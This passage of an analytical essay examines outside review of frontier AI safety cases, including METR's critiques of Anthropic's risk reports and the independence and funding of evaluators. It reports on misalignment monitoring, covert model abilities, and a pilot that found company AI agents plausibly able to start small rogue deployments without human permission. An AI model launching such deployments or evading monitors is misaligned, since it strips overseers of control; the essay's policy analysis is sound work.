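Researchers who recommend safety cases for frontier AI point out that nuclear plants and aircraft makers already use them. The York critique's main argument is that AI developers can't rely on those industries' experience if they borrow the name and leave out the methods. This is a good argument, but its strength depends on how well safety cases have worked in those industries. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence that they work, even where they are used properly. The critique therefore shows that frontier developers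 have one less reason to trust their safety cases, but not that the older practice would have kept people safer.

Safety engineers also disagree among themselves about good practice. In an influential paper, Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should consider a "risk case", which argues that a system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence, among others, examined risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. But the idea still seems worth keeping, because the counter-cases against DeepMind are a lot like risk cases and produced some of the review's clearest criticisms.

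### Accepting a verdict without accepting the argument

In its review of 20 October, on misalignment, METR again accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument for it.

In its August report, Anthropic broke the risk from misaligned models into parts and made a claim about each. It claimed, for example, that the expected harm from known misalignment was low, that it would very likely have noticed severe misalignment that appeared across many situations, and that its precautions would probably limit the harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It also claimed to have considered enough of the ways a catastrophe might happen. According to Mowshowitz, who reviewed the report claim by claim, Anthropic thought these claims together implied a very low risk but rated it "low" because it was uncertain.

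Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

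Anthropic and METR give the same answer on whether Anthropic's models were dangerous in July, but how long that answer will last depends on their reasons. Anthropic's argument would give some grounds for confidence in a more capable model, provided that its training and monitoring were as good, whereas METR's main reason would no longer hold once a model became capable enough. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic recognizes part of this problem, since it accepts that many of its other claims would fail if its models had strong covert abilities.

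The claim that Anthropic considered enough routes to catastrophe is especially difficult to check. Mowshowitz rejects it because the report lists eight routes, all involving intentional harm, and leaves out honest mistakes and sloppy code. He argues that if a developer prepared specifically for those eight dangers, its success in guarding against them is little evidence of how it would handle unexpected ones. Barrett and colleagues had a similar worry about DeepMind, pointing out that unreliability alone could also cause severe harm. Neither CAE nor Assurance 2.0 can guarantee that a list of dangers is complete, because a reviewer can only look for omissions and may not think of them all.

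### Thresholds that developers set for themselves

Developers also judge models against thresholds in their own safety frameworks. DeepMind, for example, defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. It sets an alert threshold below each level. If a model stays under the alert threshold, DeepMind assumes that any model it develops before the next regular round of tests will stay under the critical level.

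A written threshold makes a company easier to criticize, because outsiders can compare what it promised with what it did. But the company still decides what the threshold means and usually whether a model has reached it, and it can change the wording. Anthropic's August report lists two changes since its previous report, one to the threshold for automated AI research and one to that for new biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz found the new research wording harder to follow but acceptable. He was more worried about the weapons threshold, which now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human experts.

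In its November review, METR judged that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk but had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold for automated research. The two judgements are compatible, because an early warning should precede the danger, but they don't settle whether Anthropic should already have issued a warning.

Two honest people can disagree about whether a threshold has been crossed. Suppose, to simplify, that a company promises to act once AI doubles the speed of its research. It could measure speed by how much each researcher produces or by how quickly its models improve, and the two measures may give different answers. It must also decide how sure it has to be. Anthropic's private estimate of its own speed-up was just under two, but possibly higher. Given that estimate, a company that acts only when a doubling is more likely than not would wait, while a company that acts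 once it can no longer rule out a doubling would act now. The second rule makes more sense for an early warning, because a company that waits until it is sure may lose the time the warning was meant to give it. It would be better still to write the required confidence into the threshold before anyone measures anything.

Mowshowitz expects a developer to rewrite or otherwise ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He thinks companies should be able to change their thresholds, since they would never dare to write strict ones that were permanent. But he thinks they should need much stronger reasons to change one, particularly when a model is about to cross it.

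Anthropic's chief executive disagrees in the case of his own company. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the changes to the company's scaling policy as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, because a company that learns its threshold was badly written should be able to correct it. Longino would also let people revise their standards, but not judge their own success in private. A company that writes the threshold, measures the model and revises the wording comes close to doing that. Publishing the new wording lets others object to it, but only after it has taken effect. Outsiders could more easily tell a correction from an excuse if the company had to explain a change to them before it tested the next model.

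### Do standards have to come before audits?

An accountant can audit a company because she and its directors know the rules for keeping accounts. One might argue by analogy that AI auditors can do little until there are standards to audit against. Barrett and colleagues give this view some support in their review of DeepMind's case, where they say that nobody can conduct an external review until the developer has fully defined the property it claims. Cotra also thinks that talk of auditing is premature, but she would not start by writing standards. People do not yet share an understanding of how large the risk of losing control of AI is, what companies are doing about it or how well that works, and she thinks they need one before they can agree on standards. She eventually wants technical standards that are enforced across the industry and internationally.

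Clymer and colleagues suggested "concretising" good safety arguments into hard standards that developers would have to meet. Feakins and colleagues at York object to fixed standards for a different reason. They argue that regulators ask for safety cases because rigid rules do not suit every system, and that turning the case into a set of rules would lose its main advantage. They would presumably say the same about a mature technology.

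People who argue about whether to fix standards now often have different kinds of standard in mind. A rule that a model must score below some figure on a hacking test depends on a scientific judgement about what the score means, which nobody can yet make with much confidence. A model may also soon become too capable for the test to be informative. But developers do not need better science to define the harm they are ruling out, state where a model will run, list their unresolved doubts and commit to the wording of a threshold before they measure against it. DeepMind could have defined the harm and stated where its model would run in 2025 with a few extra paragraphs.

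Reviewers can start work before standards are complete. Barrett and colleagues had no agreed definition of severe harm, so they published one that others can now dispute. METR's reviewers had no settled test for misalignment, but they could still explain why Anthropic's evidence was too weak to support its argument. Accountants started checking one another's books before they had a full set of rules, and AI evaluators will probably learn which rules they need from reviews like these. In the meantime, a regulator could reasonably require every developer to define its terms and list its unresolved doubts, while leaving the pass marks for tests open to revision.

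## Must a developer act on the criticism it receives?

Even if reviewers show that a safety case fails, the developer can read their findings and change nothing. Longino's condition of uptake is meant to prevent this. But a developer may describe anything from a polite reply to a cancelled release as responding to criticism, so it matters which of these it owes its critics.

### Four ways to respond

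Suppose a critic tells the developer with the forty practice networks that ten minutes on each was too short. The developer could acknowledge the criticism by thanking her and mentioning it in an appendix. It could answer with reasons, perhaps by publishing records showing that most real attackers give up within ten minutes. It could revise its argument by repeating the test with a week for each network, or by claiming only that the model failed within ten minutes. Or it could change its decision by postponing the release or adding a filter that blocks hacking requests.

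A developer can do the last of these without the others. If it quietly added the filter and never answered her, the model would be safer, but nobody outside would know whether the test had been adequate or whether to trust the next one.

Longino requires at least a reasoned answer to criticism. The philosopher Teemu Lari explains in *What counts as relevant criticism?* (2024) that, on her account, a community has to respond to all appropriate criticism by either defending or revising what the critic attacked, so thanking the critic is not enough. If the defence fails, the community has to revise, since Longino also expects its beliefs to change over time in response to criticism.

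Her condition concerns what people believe, so it doesn't require a developer to change its decisions. A scientist who gives up a theory may have nothing further to do, but a company that stops believing its model is safe still has to decide whether to keep selling it. In principle, it could admit the critic was right and withdraw the safety claim, but keep the model on the market. Preventing this requires a further rule, which has to come from the company's own policy or from the law.

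Developers can also concede an objection and change nothing. The commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* describes several places in the company's August report where Anthropic more or less granted the commentator's objections but kept its conclusions. This can be reasonable, since an objection may defeat one step of an argument while other steps still support the conclusion. But the developer then has to explain which steps those are, or readers can't tell whether the conclusion survived the objection or nobody reconsidered it.

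### What if the critic rejects the developer's goals?

Longino requires a community to answer only relevant criticism, and Lari noticed that this causes a problem when a critic rejects the community's goals. In *The Fate of Knowledge*, Longino limits the duty to criticisms that affect whether the community reaches its goals, but she also argues that the goals themselves are open to criticism. A critic who attacks a goal does nothing to help anyone reach it, and may well distract them. So the first principle allows the community to ignore a critic whom the second requires it to answer.

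Lari's example is economics. Some feminist economists argue that their discipline should study how societies provide what people need to live, including unpaid work such as raising children, and use interviews and fieldwork as well as statistics. Most economists define their subject by its methods, such as modelling people as making rational choices. The critics are therefore asking for a different kind of knowledge rather than improvements to existing models.

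Mainstream economists have mostly not replied to the critics. Lari searched a citation database for references to a 1995 paper in which Julie Nelson challenged the definition of economics as the study of rational choice. He found hardly any in mainstream economics journals, even though a leading journal had published the paper. Many economists have stated the opposite view of their discipline, but Lari doesn't count this as a response because they gave no arguments against the critics.

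He solves the problem by separating two discussions. In one, people take a goal as given and argue about whether their methods and assumptions serve it. They may reasonably set aside criticism that has no bearing on that goal. In the other, they argue about whether the goal is worth pursuing. There, they can't dismiss a critic for failing to serve the goal, since that would be circular. The critic has to appeal to something broader, such as the widely shared view that science should produce knowledge that benefits people, and if she does, she deserves a response.

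The critic may still be wrong. Lari thinks that economists have decent replies, for instance that sociologists already know how to do fieldwork and could do this research better. A critic who wants a new goal also has to consider what the community would give up to pursue it.

The same distinction helps when a critic rejects a developer's definition of acceptable risk. In its February report, Anthropic judged that its development and release of AI so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test", because the risks were low and the company was in a position to do several beneficial things. Suppose a hospital patient doesn't dispute any of the test results but objects that a company shouldn't count its own future good works as a reason to expose her to danger.

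A critic might object that a company's policy allows too much risk. The company has to answer her, although a tester measuring the risk can ignore her objection for the moment because it doesn't bear on the measurement. Replying that the risk is acceptable under the company's own policy would be circular, because she is disputing that policy. The company could address her objection by arguing that she benefits too, that a stricter limit would delay useful medical research, or that less careful companies would take its place, though she might reject all of these arguments.

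Lari was writing about science, where most people roughly agree on the purpose. A company also exists to make money, and the patient has no reason to share that aim. But a company that publishes a safety claim is asking outsiders to rely on it, so it can hardly treat their safety as irrelevant to how it defines "safe". The patient's objection therefore deserves an answer, even if she owns no shares and has never used the product.

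Some critics reject the goals of evaluators as well. The essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* objects that evaluation organizations assume companies may carry on until somebody shows a particular system to be dangerous. It argues that this puts the burden of proof on the public, when it should fall on the companies. On Lari's account, an evaluator can't just reply that its job is to test models and that others decide who bears the burden, because the critic is asking whether the job is worth doing in that form. The evaluator could answer better by pointing to safety cases, which presume that a system is unsafe, but it would then have to show that its own reviews make the same presumption.

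### How often do developers respond in public?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to count how often developers act on what outsiders find.

They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to rest on empirical evidence, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to what might be a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks. In Lari's terms, then, these critics were reporting the kinds of danger that the companies had already promised to watch for, not disputing the companies' goals.

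The researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 (86 percent) of the 179 findings that met their preset criteria for significant risk. They counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had explicitly linked it to the finding. Policymakers did not do much better. The researchers documented some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

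These numbers don't measure how often developers violate Longino's condition. The definition covers only practical measures, so a developer that carefully and correctly explained to an evaluator why a finding was mistaken would still be among the 154, even though it had done what Longino asks. The researchers were looking for changed decisions, which is a stronger response than she requires.

The study also can't detect private fixes. A company may repair a flaw without announcing it, or announce the repair without mentioning who found the flaw, perhaps to avoid admitting that its own staff had missed it. METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage gives an example of fixes made privately. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues. The published version listed 9 and 3, some of them new, and METR explained in a footnote that Anthropic had dealt with many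 of the earlier issues beforehand. Those were corrections to a document, while the Belfer researchers were looking for changes to models and safeguards, but companies can make those changes privately too.

Classifying the responses also takes judgement. If an evaluator finds that a model gives dangerous advice about viruses, and the developer adds a filter that catches half of the requests, researchers might disagree about whether that response is proportionate. Developers also had little time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 before the study appeared.

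It would take many private fixes or misjudged responses to reverse the result, though. If the researchers had wrongly rejected 30 responses, 124 of the 179 findings, or 69 percent, would still lack one. For most of the significant findings to have led to a fix, companies must have privately fixed at least 65 of the 154 that lack a response, about two in five. That could have happened, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

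A developer that secretly repairs a flaw makes its customers safer, but it gives outsiders no more reason to believe its next safety claim. The researchers conclude only that there is limited public evidence that developers respond to criticism consistently, in ways that others can attribute and verify. They think formal duties to respond, modelled on those in older industries, would help.

Developers sometimes publicly act on criticism. OpenAI, for instance, widened its internal monitoring after outside researchers tested it and found gaps.

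### Following one criticism through

METR's review of Anthropic's February report on automated research is unusually easy to follow because METR published two versions of it. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but its tests had become less useful for showing this. The model had scored at or near the top of the scale on most tasks in one internal set of research tasks. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could have ruled out that it was equivalent to an entry-level researcher only if it had scored under 0.6.

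Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether three months' work on the tools and software around the model could enable the model to replace an entry-level researcher. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it could.

METR obtained the questions and some details about the answers. Five of the 16 respondents had first given a different answer, and Anthropic had contacted them. Anthropic explained that the five had been forecasting a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them had never directly answered that the model fell short. In addition, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so Anthropic could have reported the same result if all 16 had put the chance at 40 percent.

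METR's reviewers sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft review on 14 April, and two finished versions of the review on 27 April. The original version judged Anthropic's report as it stood and found five significant and four minor issues. The updated version, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, took into account the changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

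| METR's objection | METR's grade | Change METR expected |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one | Significant | State that one person never directly answered |
| The lowest answer covered every chance from 0 to 50 percent | Significant | None |
| People are poor judges of how AI affects their own work | Significant | None |
| Ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic speed-up | Significant | None |
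| Anthropic assumed, without an argument, that AI research would give early warning for other fields | Significant | None |
| The report left out that the survey asked about "modest" improvements | Minor | Add the word "modest" |
| Anthropic followed up only with staff whose answers implied more risk | Minor | None |
| The survey's title and wording may have encouraged reassuring answers | Minor | None |
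| Only 16 people answered | Minor | None |

METR therefore expected Anthropic to resolve two of the nine issues, both by changing the wording. It was right to want the miscounted answer corrected, since readers of the original text would have thought the staff were unanimous. But neither change required Anthropic to collect any evidence or reconsider how much a survey of this kind could show.

The objection about speed is the hardest to set aside. In the same report, Anthropic described the dangerous ability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams, but its argument dealt only with full automation. METR gave the example of AI systems that do all the engineering and run and analyse every experiment, while people only choose the direction of the research. This wouldn't be full automation, but it could still speed up progress greatly.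 METR was applying Anthropic's own definition, so even the narrower of Longino's two principles required a response. METR's updated review doesn't record one.

Anthropic may have responded to METR's criticism later. In its August report it estimated how much AI had sped up its research, the subject METR had said was missing. It also listed a new threshold for automated research and changes to how it governs and reviews its risk reports. But its models had become much more capable by then, and it might have made the same changes without METR's criticism. Anthropic could easily have removed the doubt by listing METR's nine objections with a sentence or two on what it had done about each.

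METR did something similar by publishing both versions of its review. It advised readers to use the original, which described the report as METR first received it. METR had already done the same with Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, reviewing both the text of 11 February and a revised text of 3 March. Publishing both versions is better than adding a footnote. If a reviewer publishes only after the developer has corrected its report, readers will think the developer was more careful than it was, and they won't learn which kinds of mistake it tends to make.

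None of this changed Anthropic's decision about the model, and METR didn't think it should. METR graded none of the issues as critical, meaning severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the main conclusion. But, as the first section described, it accepted the verdict partly because of evidence from the months after the release. Without outside evidence, it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if the answers had been too weak.

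METR began its official review on 6 March, weeks after the model's public release. Its criticism could have led Anthropic to withdraw the model but came too late to affect the release. The essay on evaluation regimes is right that if a developer may release a model on an inadequate argument and let months of use make up for it, the public carries the risk in the meantime.

That was probably a small risk with Claude Opus 4.6, which does seem to have been too weak to automate research. It would be worse to treat Anthropic's July models the same way, because METR thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. When a model is near such a threshold, its developer can't count on public use to show afterwards that its first argument hadn't mattered.

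### When may a developer stop answering?

A duty to answer every critic forever would be easy to abuse. Tobacco companies paid for research that kept the dangers of smoking in dispute long after most scientists had accepted them, and opponents of climate policy later did something similar. People who manufacture doubt this way benefit even if they don't win the argument, because their opponents spend time replying and governments delay acting.

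Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner, both of whom the second section described as critics of Longino, proposed a test for harmful dissent in a 2015 paper on climate scepticism. They think that dissent can hold back knowledge as well as advance it, because scientists waste time on bad objections and may become afraid to work on some subjects. On their account, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful when four things are true together:

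- Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
- The dissenting research violates established standards.
- The dissenters are unwilling to accept risks to producers, and so push risks onto the public.
- Producers and the public are largely different people.

Applied to AI, their test treats the two sides of a safety dispute differently. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model can help people grow a dangerous virus, and the developer pays for a series of sloppy studies that each call for one more trial before anyone acts. Meanwhile, the developer keeps selling the model and the public bears the risk. This dissent meets all four conditions. Now suppose a rival company pays for an equally sloppy study claiming that a safe model is dangerous. If people believe it, the developer loses sales and its customers lose a useful product, but the rival hasn't shifted a danger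 from producers onto the public. The rival's study therefore doesn't meet all four conditions, however dishonest it is.

That asymmetry suits a field in which readers are supposed to presume a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. It also means the developer needs another way to handle false alarms.

Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that tests of this kind can work at all. In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), they argue that nobody can reliably identify the dissent that deserves no hearing. People with bad motives can raise good objections, and motives are hard to establish. Scientists also often disagree about which standards a study has to meet. An institution that tries to exclude bad dissent may therefore silence useful critics too. The AIDS activists described earlier rejected the accepted standard for a tidy clinical trial, and a strict rule against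 violating standards might have kept them out of the discussion.

Their warning is a good reason not to let developers dismiss criticism because of the critic's motives. If a rival paid for a study, readers should check its data more carefully, but the data may still be right. Limits on a duty to respond are safer when they depend on what the critic has argued and whether anyone has answered it.

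Lari mentions two limits of this kind, which he thinks apply even to arguments about a community's goals. Critics shouldn't keep repeating an objection after they have received an adequate response. And when many critics challenge a whole field, a few researchers shouldn't have to do an unfair share of the replying, a point he takes from Kristina Rolin. A developer could respect both limits by publishing each answer once and referring later critics to it, but it would have to reopen the matter if someone brought new evidence. Overwork is also a weaker excuse for a company than for a few academics, because the company chose to put the product on the market and can hire people to answer objections.

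A developer can fairly ask critics to be specific, because it can't answer somebody who writes only that AI is dangerous. A critic who writes that ten minutes was too short has identified a step in the argument. The patient who rejected Anthropic's cost-benefit test was also specific, although she disputed a value rather than a measurement. The company should read her letter even if she hasn't learned the notation of safety cases.

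How a developer must respond to criticism should depend on what the critic has shown. One option is to tie the response to METR's grades. The developer could leave a minor issue until the next edition of the report. It would have to give a reasoned answer to a significant issue, and make a more cautious claim until it had done so. A critical issue would require it to reconsider its decision to release the model. Rivals could abuse this last rule by submitting an alarming objection before every release, so the grade should depend on evidence that others can check. If another team got the model into six of the forty networks and supplied the logs, the developer should hold the model back until it has examined the logs. An unsupported claim that the test was too short should get a written answer but shouldn't stop a release.

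All these rules depend on someone deciding whether an answer was adequate. A developer that decides this alone can declare any objection settled and treat anyone who raises it again as a nuisance. METR can disagree publicly, as it did in a May review that Anthropic could have vetoed but chose not to. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who help choose the company's directors, may also request an outside review of a risk report. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, the trust had not done so for the August edition.

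## Do critics and developers meet as intellectual equals?

When a developer and a critic disagree about whether an answer is adequate, the critic may give way because she hopes to test the company's next model, or because the company pays her employer, rather than because the developer has persuaded her. Longino's condition of tempered equality is meant to prevent this.

Expertise still counts under this condition. People may reasonably listen more to a virologist than to a lawyer on how hard it is to grow a virus. But control over access, money or careers doesn't make anyone's argument better. Neither does independence, since an outsider with no ties to the company can still be wrong about the virus.

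### Don't developers simply know more?

The engineers who trained a model often know more about it than an evaluator does, because they have watched it for months and the evaluator may have had three weeks. Developers might therefore object that equality makes no sense here. But suppose a critic says ten minutes was too short for each of the forty practice networks, and an engineer answers that the model always stopped making progress after four minutes. If she shows the critic the logs, she has turned her knowledge into an argument, and the critic should probably give way. If she says only that anyone who had seen the logs would agree, and the company won't release them, the company is winning the dispute because it controls the evidence.

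No one person or organization knows the most about everything a safety claim depends on. A model's engineers know how it behaves, but a clinic's network manager knows better what an attacker would find on the clinic's network. METR knew much less than Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6, yet its reviewers noticed that Anthropic had miscounted an answer in its own staff survey. People should give weight to expertise on the particular point in dispute rather than defer to a company on everything because it built the model.

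### Four companies and one evaluator

METR's pilot with AI developers shows how dependence can affect an evaluator's work even if nobody orders it to change a conclusion. In February and March 2026, METR assessed whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The companies shared their internal models and told METR how staff used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and after each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose, METR wrote a single public report.

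METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them very robust against attempts to stop them. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months. None of the companies could veto the report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. This was progress, because METR had to submit some earlier reports to companies for approval.

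Each company could still have left the pilot silently until it first approved some of its non-public information for publication. Because METR prepared the private reports before that step, a company could apparently have read METR's assessment of it and then withdrawn. Readers know that four companies took part, but they would not have found out if a fifth had started and left.

The companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledges was subjective. Companies removed a number of interesting supporting details without any note in the text.

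METR also held back. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety. METR says that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions along the way. It stands by its conclusions and calls the pilot an excellent step forward, but also writes that it was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

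This defence is fairly convincing for the main conclusion, which can't have been welcome to any of the four companies. A careful evaluator would also drop a claim that was both weak and beside the point. But METR doesn't say whether it applied the same rule to favourable claims. If it dropped weak unfavourable claims but kept equally weak favourable ones, the report would make the companies look better than its notes did, even if every remaining sentence were true.

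The missing comparisons are a greater loss. A customer choosing between four suppliers would like to know which one monitors its agents worst, but the company ranked last would have had the best reason to leave. METR may well have had to choose between ranking the companies and keeping them all. It was probably right to keep them, because it obtained evidence about the industry that few other outsiders had. But it left out the comparisons at least partly because it needed the companies' goodwill, which is the kind of reason tempered equality rules out, and not because anyone had shown that comparisons would mislead readers.

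### Who sets the terms and the questions

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) considers an evaluation independent only if evaluators can use their own judgement about methods, interpret the results and communicate their findings, all without undue influence. That influence may come from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and other infrastructure.

By this definition, METR's pilot was partly independent. METR chose to ask about rogue deployments and drew its own conclusions, but it relied on what the companies supplied and could not share everything it learned. Other evaluators have had less freedom. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a market in which frontier developers largely control what evaluators assess, who tests, who pays and what becomes public.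 Developers can set the terms because they have usually volunteered for the evaluation or commissioned it. They have also reportedly limited access to details of their models and demanded results at very short notice.

A short deadline can influence a conclusion as effectively as a veto. An evaluator with three days to test forty networks may have to accept the ten-minute limit because she has no time to try a longer one. She can disclose this in her report, but by setting the deadline, the developer has already ensured that she can't refute its claim.

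A reader commenting on METR's summary of the pilot put the problem well: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This may be less true than it was in the spring, because Anthropic and OpenAI publicly promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, and either would embarrass itself by throwing one out. But the risk of embarrassment is a weak restraint, because a company can let an agreement expire and say it is changing partners.

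### Who pays

In its October update, Anthropic said it wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. It also named Accenture as one of its evaluators. Accenture's work includes red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture for this work and that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic also acknowledged that there is no settled way of funding independent evaluation.

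An evaluator that the developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, because the developer may not hire it again after a harsh report. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could go from one credit-rating agency to another until their securities got the top rating. Other industries have run experiments on how strongly payment influences auditors.

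Accenture would also have a financial interest in Claude's success even if somebody else paid for the evaluation. Nine months before the evaluation deal, Anthropic (2025) announced that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group to help businesses use Claude, and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on it. If Accenture's evaluators reported that Claude was unsafe, their colleagues would find it harder to sell services built around it. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic in the way the criteria forbid, and it would damage its reputation if it vouched for a dangerous product. It also knows how ordinary businesses use AI, which many specialist evaluators don't. But an outsider has less reason to believe a favourable report from a company that earns money when people use the product.

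Kalkar and colleagues think evaluators should not sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate, a rule they adapt from American law on financial auditors. That rule wouldn't clearly cover Accenture's other business with Anthropic, since Accenture helps its own clients use Anthropic's product. A suitable rule for AI would also have to cover evaluators who profit from the product's success.

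The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) goes further, saying that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is too strong, because the US government's CAISI tested DeepSeek's models without asking, and academics routinely test public models. The claim is much closer to true for unreleased models, which outsiders can rarely test unless the developer invites them.

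### Friends, colleagues and a "monoculture"

*Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (Bogen, O'Shaughnessy and Gueorguieva, Center for Democracy and Technology, 2026) describes "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and the staff of frontier developers. The two groups share professional and social networks and "similar schools of thought" about AI risk. Kalkar and colleagues quote the paper's concern that this could produce an ideological "monoculture".

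Evaluators also have ties to one another. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) examines the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organizations that asks frontier developers to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. It describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluation organizations, and staff move among all three. The chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. A METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce, which now evaluates OpenAI. So if METR and Transluce agreed about a model, their agreement would be somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected evaluators.

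The Forum has published minimum conditions for independent evaluations, but Bak-Coleman finds gaps in them. The employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending job offers. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns them, but apparently the competitor may still control them. Evaluators could fix these gaps quite easily by, for example, declaring job offers and excluding people who have recently left the company.

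Evaluators who don't share the developer's assumptions are harder to find. Suppose the engineer and the evaluator both learned to test hacking skill on the same course, where the normal time limit was ten minutes per network. Both will accept that limit, although neither has bribed or frightened the other and they may never have met. Harding's argument about shared biases applies here, and a conflict-of-interest form won't reveal such a bias. Evaluators can't avoid everyone who has worked for a developer, because few other people know how to train a frontier model. They would do better to add people from other fields to each team and let them question its methods.

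### The case that METR cannot check Anthropic

Gyges made the fullest case against METR in September, after Amodei had suggested it as the kind of organization that could be embedded in AI companies. Gyges's most serious objection is that METR isn't independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant would generally count as conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she was auditing, and it would also matter if her managers had such ties, because they control her career. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for auditors.

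Gyges argues that METR's finances aren't separate from Anthropic's either. METR accepts free access in the form of tokens, the units in which AI companies sell the use of their models. Tokens are the companies' main product, and the ones METR receives could be worth millions of dollars.

The donations are harder to trace. Coefficient Giving, a large funder of non-profit work on AI, gets most of its money from people who have invested in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded the organization from which METR split off. METR has mostly cut that tie, but its recent funding includes ten million dollars from a programme that Coefficient Giving funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone understood the money would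 end up at METR, but concedes that this can't be proved.

METR is also small, with about 35 employees, only some of whom work directly on evaluating models. Anthropic has thousands of employees and millions of users. Gyges argues that even a wholly independent METR could not record everything that matters inside Anthropic, let alone check it.

Anthropic can take back any power METR has, whereas a bank's supervisor works for the government, and bankers who break the law can go to prison. Gyges points out that societies mostly let industries regulate themselves where government control would threaten free speech, as with age ratings for films and video games. Amodei claims that AI might threaten human survival, which film studios don't claim about their products.

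These weaknesses make one another worse. A supervisor with friends at a bank could still fine it, and a stranger with no legal powers might still have little reason to go easy on the bank. An evaluator with neither distance nor legal power has to rely on her own integrity. Outsiders can't tell whether friendship or the fear of losing access has softened her judgement. That is a problem even if nobody at METR has faked a result, and Gyges praises METR's candour.

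### What can METR answer?

METR lists the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and Britain's AI Security Institute among its donors, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. With donors this varied, no single one is likely to control its findings. But METR's ban on gifts from developers' employees doesn't cover a foundation whose donors have invested in Anthropic, so it doesn't answer Gyges's main financial objection.

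The free tokens are partly unavoidable, since METR has to run a model to test it. But METR also uses them for research and engineering, which saves it money. It could answer this objection by paying for those uses, or at least publishing what the free tokens are worth.

METR's conflict-of-interest policy tells staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether an unaffiliated, reasonable person who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman quotes this test with approval and thinks the whole network of evaluators might fail it. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators depended on charities linked to the oil industry. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because donors may fund AI evaluators out of fear of AI and could bias them towards alarm. The test also relies on METR's own staff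 to imagine what a reasonable person would think. It would be better for METR to hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly, as Gyges suggests.

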